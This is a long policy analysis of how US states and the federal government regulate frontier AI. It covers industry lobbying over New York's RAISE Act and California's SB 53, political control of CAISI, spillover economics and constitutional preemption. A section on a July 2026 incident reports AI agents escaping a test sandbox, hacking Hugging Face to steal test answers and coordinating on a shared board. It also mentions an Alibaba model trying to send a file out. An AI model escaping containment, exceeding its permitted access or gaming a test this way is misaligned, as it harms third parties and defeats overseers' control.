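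Bardhan and Mookherjee's model predicts equal capture at both levels when conditions are the same. Local government is easier to capture if its voters know less, if the lobby is better organised locally, or if each district has its own dominant party while the national contest is close. It can be harder to capture if local results are less predictable, because the lobby then has less reason to invest in the favourite. National lobbies can also spend their money wherever it buys the most votes, which makes influence in Washington cheaper. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that only evidence from a particular place can settle the question.

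For frontier AI, the model gives some reason to worry about capture in the states, because Democrats dominate politics in California and New York while control of Congress is closely contested. The industry is organised in much the same way at both levels, since the same companies lobby at each. But the model assumes a single lobby, and AI developers often disagree with each other. It also deals with elections, whereas a regulator's staff make many decisions that are never put to voters.

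### How New York's law changed

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it didn't become law in that form. A New York governor can ask for changes to a bill after lawmakers pass it, then sign it once they agree to amend it the following year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's proposal replaced the original text with a near copy of California's SB 53. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026.

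| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those spending over $100 million on computing for training | Those with over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Same as the proposal |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | California's narrower rule | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
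| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, recovered some of what Hochul had removed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that, besides the 72-hour deadline, they got an office with power to write regulations and wording that makes companies describe their safety measures in "detail". But they could not get her to stop using California's text as the base. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions carried over from California are about a 95% match to the original.

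Several industry groups had pressed for such changes. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) says NetChoice and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature and then turned to the governor. The network is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that supported a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other New York bills. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act.

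The industry association Tech:NYC asked for a law closer to California's. Dayen reports in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, another opponent of the bill, held fundraisers for Hochul shortly before she made her proposal. But supporters of the bill raised money for her too. San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign.

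Hochul's opponents can point to 84% public support for the original bill in polls, and to the 79 letters that legislators received, 73 of which were in favour. In her defence, matching California is a reasonable aim, since complying with two different laws costs more than complying with one. She also refused several trade groups' demands for a veto.

This is good evidence that the industry influenced the law, but it doesn't prove capture. Hochul gave one group almost exactly the text it wanted, against the wishes of the legislature and apparently of most voters. But nobody has shown that she would have done otherwise without the fundraisers, and she might have preferred a law that California's governor had already defended.

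The amendment probably weakened oversight. Without it, the law would have taken effect in March 2026 and required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that showed a higher risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to tell New York when its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Under the final text, the reporting duty doesn't begin until January 2027, and even then it would probably not cover such a hack.

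The new revenue threshold more clearly benefited particular companies. City & State notes that many AI companies attract millions or billions of dollars in venture capital but have little or no revenue. Hochul's version exempts them from the heavier duties even if they train very powerful models. Venture capital firms, which own stakes in such companies, had fought the bill hard.

### Bills that developers liked

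The leading developers supported California's two laws on AI auditors. Anthropic endorsed them in August 2026 and OpenAI hours before Governor Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. But Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian system of standards.

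Developers have reason to like California's independent AI audits. The audits are voluntary, and a company that gets one may find it easier to limit its liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Support from developers is weak evidence of capture, because a good law can also be cheap for a company to obey. The order Newsom issued nine days after signing the bills is evidence against capture, because a governor working for the developers would have had little reason to issue it. It directed state agencies to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier developers and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

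San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed outside audits after technology lobbyists objected. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and eventually endorsed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, didn't respond to a request for records of his contacts with industry, and the legislature declined to release them. Without those records, the public can't tell whether the amendments were a fair compromise or something worse.

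OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53 fits Stigler's theory only loosely. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested the company might have motives besides preventing a catastrophe. Complying with stricter monitoring rules would probably be cheaper for OpenAI than for a smaller competitor. But OpenAI made the request just after its own agents carried out the Hugging Face hack, and the new rules would have applied to OpenAI as well.

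### Election money

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, their executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

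Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future backs candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to federal filings reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

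The two networks fought mainly over Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against him, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Think Big, a group in the Leading the Future network, spent more than $8 million opposing Bores, who lost in June.

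Money went to both sides, so the result doesn't show that the industry bought the seat. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue. But legislators considering a similar bill will have noticed what happened to him. Stigler expected industries to help replace representatives who refuse them.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge says super PACs changed tactics after the primaries in the face of a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election. Voters can sometimes make an industry's money a liability, at least when they can see its source. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

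Interest groups target states as well as Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $65 million into political groups focused on state contests. State races are usually cheaper than congressional ones and get less press coverage, so the same sum could have more influence there.

Donors sometimes back politicians who want substantial oversight. The AI super PAC Leading the Future supported Representative Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Like the group, he wants to limit state AI laws, but he also wants to increase CAISI's budget to several times its current size and require regular audits of large developers. The donations show that the donors and Obernolte agree on a national approach, but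 they don't show that the donors wrote his bill.

### Who controls CAISI

The evidence from Washington mostly concerns politicians. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days, and Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. A month later the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

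CAISI also had little influence over the government's biggest decisions on frontier models that year. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

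Presidents are supposed to direct executive agencies, and voters can remove a president who does it badly. The dismissal of Burns therefore looks like political control rather than industry capture. The export controls were also hard on one of the country's largest developers, and a captured government would not normally treat its own industry that way. Business leaders' role is more troubling, but Transformer doesn't report what they asked for or whether they got it. Companies could have used the same channel either to hurt Anthropic or to help it.

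Political control can still defeat the purpose of a testing office. If CAISI finds a dangerous flaw and the White House keeps the report secret, voters can't judge whether the president was right to ignore it. Developers also know that persuading a few people near the president may help them more than satisfying CAISI's scientists.

CAISI depends on the industry as well. Developers give it access voluntarily and can stop, which gives its staff a reason to avoid offending them. Some of its best people came from the companies it tests. Their experience makes them good at the job, and no public evidence shows that it has made them lenient. New York's office will also depend on developers, because it will rely on what they file. Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, told Transformer that he had sent the leading AI companies a draft long before introducing the bill and that some gave him detailed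 comments. A legislator writing a technical law needs that kind of help, and it becomes dangerous mainly when nobody else can check it.

### The White House memo to Utah

Washington has also pressured a state directly. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-page memo about HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier developers. The administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", but gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*. A Utah House committee had already approved the bill, which later died in the state Senate.

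The memo carried some weight because an executive order from the previous December had told the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws the administration considered burdensome, and had made it possible for agencies to withhold some federal grants. It is unclear whether Utah's senators were persuaded, were frightened or had their own doubts.

This was one government pressuring another. It would be industry capture only if developers had directed the White House's position, and Roll Call does not report that they did. Still, a state regulator that escapes the influence of local lobbyists can remain vulnerable to pressure from Washington.

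States differ in how vulnerable they are to pressure from the president and industry. Legislators allied with the president may take his threats more seriously. In Democratic-controlled Colorado, the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce told Roll Call that she hadn't seen much attention paid to his order. In California, Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 53, saw technology executives and their political spending as a bigger obstacle than the administration. An industry or president that wins over one party still has to deal with the states that the other party governs.

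### Teachers' unions and AI models

Dean Ball, who later proposed licensing private auditors, worried in 2024 about capture by groups outside the AI industry. He argued in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, that a specialist office created to prevent catastrophes will come under pressure to do much more.

He imagines California setting up the Frontier Model Division proposed in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. Catastrophes are rare, so its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions ask legislators to act. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models those parents use. It rechecks the developers' safety paperwork, demands internal records and perhaps encourages a lawsuit. Legislators reward it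 with more staff and wider powers.

Stigler had noticed that regulation similarly gives powerful outsiders a say in other industries' decisions. For example, the government spread television channels among small towns that broadcasters would otherwise have served less well.

A reader replied under Ball's article that refusing to create an office would not end the pressure. After a scandal, politicians would rush out new rules that could be broader and worse than a modest law passed beforehand. An existing office might at least absorb some of the anger.

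Both describe possibilities, and neither offers a case from AI regulation. Ball's scenario depends on an office with too little real work, which looks less likely after the hacks of 2026. Current state laws also leave less room for expansion than SB 1047 would have. That bill would have let the division change the computing threshold for modified models on its own. New York's office can add reporting requirements, but it needs the legislature to change which companies the law covers.

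A federal agency might resist this kind of pressure somewhat better, for the reason Madison gave. A teachers' union with great power in Sacramento would have to compete in Washington with software companies, home-schooling parents and the armed forces. But if a federal agency did give in, it would restrict AI tutors in every state.

### Whether developers can pick the mildest regulator

Having several regulators protects the public only if a developer can't choose among them. A company can choose Delaware's corporate law by incorporating there, but it can't avoid New York's AI law by moving its headquarters, because the law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to Mondaq. A developer that sells in California, New York and Illinois must obey all three states' laws, so it faces the strictest rule on each subject unless it wins lenient rules in all three.

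It can avoid this if one government accepts another's approval. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to avoid duplicating the rules of similar democratic governments. According to PYMNTS, it suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An agreement with CAISI, one such agency, is voluntary, so a developer could have replaced a state duty with a commitment it was free to withdraw. The three states allow a much narrower substitution, only for incident reporting and only under federal standards they have designated.

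Developers can also seek more favorable laws in a new state. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if a developer had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Illinois still went on to enact a tougher law, SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

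Lobbying is easier for the industry when states copy each other's laws, because if the first state passes a mild law and the others adopt it, lobbyists only have to win outright in the first state. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an unnamed source who feared that California's SB 53, meant as a minimum, would "suddenly become the ceiling". OpenAI welcomes this copying. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls it "reverse federalism", in which states agree on a common baseline that Congress can later adopt. New York followed California on most points, but Illinois then went further on audits, so the baseline has not become a firm limit.

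On the public evidence, developers have had more visible success in state capitals, while CAISI has suffered more from political control. This doesn't make Washington the safer choice, because Congress has no frontier AI law for lobbyists to weaken, which would suit an industry that wanted no regulation. If Congress passed one, the same donors would try to shape it, and a single success would affect the whole country.

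State and federal governments could each reduce their weakness with modest changes. New York could publish a governor's proposed amendments before lawmakers agree to them, and California could release its legislators' correspondence with lobbyists. Congress could require CAISI to publish its assessments on a fixed schedule, redacting only for security and trade secrets, so that the White House would have to break the law to suppress one.

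## Risks, companies and information that cross borders

Because developers sell the same models nationwide, one state's rules can help or harm people in other states. Economists have long studied which level of government should handle such spillovers.

### Oates's theorem

If one town wants a library and its neighbour would rather have a swimming pool, both can get what they want by each paying for its own. A national government that gives every town the same thing will disappoint at least one of them. Wallace Oates turned this idea into his decentralisation theorem in a 1972 book, *Fiscal Federalism*. As Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016) put it in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, local provision of a public good is at least as good as central provision if there are no spillovers and no economies of scale, meaning that a larger provider would not do the job more cheaply.

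Local provision also has to offer some advantage. According to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025), Oates expected gains from local provision when people have different preferences and those with similar preferences live in the same places. Critics object that he assumed a central government must treat every place alike, when Congress often treats them differently.

Technical oversight of frontier AI meets almost none of these conditions. A safer model is safer in every state, and one laboratory can test it for the whole country. People disagree about how much risk to accept, but those in different states generally use the same model, so they can't have different levels of safety.

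*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* explains the usual advice that local governments should provide goods that only local people use and the central government should provide national ones. A frontier testing laboratory is a national good. A school district's use of AI tutors is much more local, so by the same reasoning states have a stronger claim to regulate it.

But larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for central government. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), a working paper from the economics network CESifo, describes a case in which local governments would spend more on a public good than the central one. Wider spillovers can then make local provision more attractive, because more people benefit from the extra spending. This could apply to frontier AI if New York built a proper laboratory while Congress kept CAISI's budget at $10 million.

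### Who gains and who pays

Suppose oversight costs $100 million a year and prevents $500 million a year of expected harm across the country, for instance by removing a one-in-200 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The country's net gain is $400 million a year. A state with 6% of the population, roughly New York's share, receives $30 million of the benefit. If it paid the whole cost from taxes, it would lose $70 million, so it would probably refuse to fund the oversight alone.

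A state would need 20% of the US population to break even on a laboratory, and California, the largest, has less than 12%. California, New York and Illinois together have about 21%, so they would gain roughly $106 million from a shared laboratory. That barely covers the cost, and each state would be tempted to let the other two pay.

If developers pay, the state's residents bear only a little of the cost, through jobs, investments and prices. If they bear 1%, the state gains $30 million for $1 million and has good reason to go ahead. But it would also have a reason to adopt a rule that cost developers $300 million and prevented only $100 million of harm.

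| | Harm prevented, whole country | Cost, whole country | State's benefit | State's cost | Worth it for the state? | Worth it for the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight at state taxpayers' expense | $500 million | $100 million | $30 million | $100 million | No | Yes |
| Oversight at developers' expense | $500 million | $100 million | $30 million | $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| A costlier rule at developers' expense | $100 million | $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | Yes | No |

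In general, a state that considers only its own residents will adopt a rule when

s × B > c × C

B is the harm the rule prevents nationally, and C is its national cost. The state's residents receive a share s of the benefit and bear a share c of the cost. The country should adopt the rule when B is greater than C. The state will make the same choice as the country if its two shares are equal. It will tend to regulate too much if its share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit, and too little if its share of the cost is larger.

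Supporters of a federal agency can use this arithmetic to argue that states will spend too little of their own money and too much of the developers'. Defenders of state regulation can reply that a levy solves the underspending, and that a state that charges one gives other Americans $470 million of protection. Neither argument shows whether a particular rule is worth its cost, and nobody has reliable estimates of how much harm oversight prevents. Current duties to publish and report are cheap for the companies they cover, so they are unlikely to resemble the $300 million rule, though a ban on releasing a model could.

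California has more to lose from a bad rule than its population suggests. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper reports that this was about 90% of all American venture capital. It also reports that the sum was three times the total for all other states combined, which would put the share nearer 75%. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus.

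A rule that cost $100 million and prevented $300 million of harm would leave Californians worse off if they bore 40% of the cost. They would pay $40 million and receive 12% of the benefit, or $36 million. California might therefore regulate too little for the country's good. A state such as Illinois, which has fewer frontier developers to lose, is more tempted to regulate too much.

### How California's rule can reach Ohio

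Companies sometimes follow a large state's rule everywhere because making one version of a product costs less than making two. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's strict rules on car emissions.

A developer first has to decide whether doing business in a state is worth the cost. Suppose it makes $5 billion a year in profit across the United States, spread in proportion to population. About $580 million of that would come from California and about $9 million from Wyoming. If each state charged the developer $100 million a year, it would stay in California and leave Wyoming.

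A company that stays in a state's market must also decide whether to follow that state's rule elsewhere. It could turn on a required filter only for users in California, but if the rule covered training, it would probably comply everywhere rather than train a second model.

In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute says any comprehensive Californian AI law would probably become the national standard, because the state has a large market and many AI companies. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compares state laws to laboratory experiments: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." For example, he says California's privacy rules on automated decisions force national companies to redesign their products. SB 53 requires much less redesign, because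 it mainly requires documents and reports.

A company is more likely to withhold a model if a state threatens it with large damages or bans models the company considers safe. The ban in New York's original RAISE Act could have led companies to do this. Moving a training run would help a developer avoid a law only if the law depended on where training took place. SB 1047's duties on computing clusters might have given their operators a reason to build in Nevada, but a developer can't avoid New York's present law by training elsewhere if it still offers its model in New York. Courts may also limit a state's power to regulate what a company does outside its borders.

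Reason gives no example of a developer withholding a frontier model or moving a training run, and its article came out before SB 53 became law. In one public dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it did release. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported. The venture capital figures also suggest that investors did not leave California in the law's first year, though they don't show where companies trained their models.

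### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is a good case for comparing what different governments could have done. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment could reach the outside only through a service for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

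Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Citing a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

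An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Commentators disagree about why. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas this one measured hacking ability. They think a bigger obstacle to mandatory reporting is the requirement that an incident show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

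Reports of earlier escapes might have helped more than a report of the attack. The agent behaviour that led to the attack emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If states had required a report within 72 hours of every escape from a test environment, New York might have received one in May or June. But OpenAI could have reported only the escapes its staff recognised.

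After the attack, state attorneys general used their general consumer protection powers. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve evidence (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama then demanded documents under its deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also describes a multistate letter demanding that OpenAI stop such tests until it could run them safely. Alabama is investigating even though it has no frontier AI law, which shows that a state can do so without a specialist regulator.

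Getting answers from OpenAI was harder. California sent the company a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state's complaint says OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Delaware, which had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier, also sent a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

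OpenAI had already let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it set limits. Mission Local reports that they could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period covers the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A government with subpoena powers doesn't have to accept such terms, although it may have to go to court to get the records.

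California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has reportedly told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court order would matter much more than those penalties, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

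A federal office with CAISI's present powers couldn't have stopped the attack either. When OpenAI disclosed the attack, it cited UK AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved, could sustain long, complex cyber operations. Knowing what a model can do evidently doesn't guarantee that its developer will contain it.

Testing models before release would also have missed part of the danger, because another model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. To prevent the attack, a regulator would probably have needed inspectors inside the company in May or June, with the power to halt the tests. Even the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model depends on an auditor finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show before the attack.

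Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, blames the attack on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving results, and wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate it. Scott Wiener thinks SB 1047, the vetoed state bill he wrote, would have covered the attack. California or the federal government could in principle pass a law requiring closer supervision of testing, so the attack is a stronger argument for new powers than for giving them to Washington.

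The federal government has a clearer advantage when the victims are outside the state. California alleges that OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking the company's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. The federal government can investigate across state lines under federal computer-crime law, and it already works with foreign police and security agencies.

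### Secrets, foreign models and other governments

A tester can't tell whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is dangerous without knowing which parts are correct. The federal government classifies much of the information needed to check. Some state officials hold federal security clearances for work on terrorism and cyberattacks, but the federal government decides who gets a clearance and what they may see.

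A state could ask cleared federal staff to run the test and report only whether the model passed. The state would get a useful answer without seeing classified information, but it couldn't check the answer. The White House could also withhold the result, as it has with CAISI's assessments.

Information about cyber threats is often easier to share, since officials can warn companies about a software flaw without revealing how they learned of it. California already sends developers' confidential incident reports to a state cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That centre would be a sensible place to exchange warnings with federal agencies.

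States also need to share information with Washington. SB 53 requires California's officials to consider risks to national security and trade secrets before they pass on a report, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The law doesn't list other states or foreign governments among the recipients. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. They find this puzzling, because those assessments may contain the information that national security officials most need.

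Foreign models are sometimes easier for a state to test than American ones, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. A state laboratory would need no agreement with the company. Private companies can test these models too. In October the AI company Cohere said that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA. A state could run similar tests or read CAISI's results when they are public.

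A state would have fewer ways than the federal government to respond to a dangerous foreign model. It could stop its own agencies from using the model, but it couldn't impose export controls or negotiate with China. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls federal export controls on advanced chips the "toothier" part of American frontier AI policy.

Foreign regulators will also hold information that American officials want. Arnold and Llerena expect the European Union's AI Office to receive useful incident reports from developers. The EU's AI Act allows it to share confidential information with countries outside the bloc that have signed suitable agreements. US states would probably have to get such information through the federal government, because they are not countries. They can still read what UK AISI publishes and consult its experts, and they can sign non-binding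 agreements with foreign governments, as California has on climate change.

Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing and information-sharing, and may be too late if they wait until the danger is obvious. New York could start negotiating access to CAISI's results now, before it has any testers of its own.

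## Who has the legal power to regulate frontier developers

Congress and the states can both regulate frontier developers. Congress has not passed a law regulating them, so state laws stand unless a court finds that they violate the Constitution. President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress, but a president can't repeal a state law.

### The constitutional rules

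States can protect their residents' health, safety and welfare without federal permission. They use this general authority, called the police power, to license electricians and close dirty restaurants. California used it to pass SB 53.

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, but its power over commerce between the states is very broad. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because many such growers together could affect the national market. Regulating a company that sells an AI model in every state is much easier to justify under the same power.

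State and federal powers to regulate frontier developers overlap. Frazier, who wants Congress to govern how companies develop models, argues that frontier AI falls "squarely and exclusively" under federal authority because it affects national security and the economy. He bases this on what he thinks the Constitution's framers intended. In practice, courts treat only a few subjects as exclusively federal, such as coining money and making treaties, and states have long regulated companies that operate nationally.

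Where state and federal law conflict, federal law wins. Congress can write into a statute which state laws it displaces, which is express preemption. Courts can also find implied preemption in two situations:

- A company can't obey both laws, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do.
- Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states.

Implied preemption requires an existing federal law, so without a federal statute on frontier developers, a company would have little basis for claiming that federal law displaces SB 53.

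Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on people buying handguns. Congress therefore couldn't order New York's DIGIT to review safety frameworks for the federal government, though it could pay the state to do so. The FRONTIER Act stays within this limit by letting state attorneys general choose whether to take part.

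The same principle limits how Congress can block state laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting because the ban gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private conduct. A bill that replaces developers' state duties with federal ones easily satisfies this rule. A bare moratorium on state AI laws would be easier to challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gave developers a right to operate free of state rules.

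Courts also limit the states when Congress hasn't legislated, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally can't favour its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

Free speech protections could also limit what governments can make developers disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked, on free speech grounds, part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and other contentious material. A developer might make a similar argument against having to publish a safety framework, whether the requirement came from a state or the federal government.

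### What the pork case decided

Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. They eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so the rule mostly affected farmers in other states. Two farming groups sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

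The producers first argued that a state can't pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The producers also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test, and lost that argument five to four.

To win, the producers needed five justices to accept both that the burden might be substantial and that a court could weigh it against the law's benefits. Each point had a majority, but only the four dissenters accepted both. Justice Barrett accepted that the burden might be substantial but didn't think judges could weigh money against animal welfare. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought judges could weigh the two but didn't think the producers had shown a substantial burden. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas rejected both points.

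*Ross* helps the states defend their frontier AI laws. SB 53 treats developers in San Francisco and Texas alike, and it isn't invalid just because companies may follow it everywhere. Preventing deaths in California is also a more obvious local benefit than improving the lives of pigs in Iowa, which was one aim of the California pork law challenged in *Ross*.

Frazier contrasts pig pens with training runs to argue that *Ross* doesn't protect state rules on model development. He also argues that the states are equal, so California's size gives it no right to shape life elsewhere, and he compares its influence to the fees New York once charged ships passing through its waters. The equality argument is weak because *Ross* let California influence farms across the country. The training argument is stronger because a court might well find the cost of a second training run a substantial burden.

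A state law that dictated how developers train models would therefore seriously test *Ross*. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are much safer from challenge, because a challenger would have to show that publishing plans, reporting accidents and hiring an auditor clearly burden the country more than they benefit the state. Even the release ban in New York's original bill might have been easier to defend than a training rule, since a developer could have withheld the model from New York and sold it elsewhere.

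### The president's order and the lawsuits

The administration turned to executive action after failing to get preemption through Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Jung reports that in November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

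President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money in a federal broadband programme that isn't meant for building networks.

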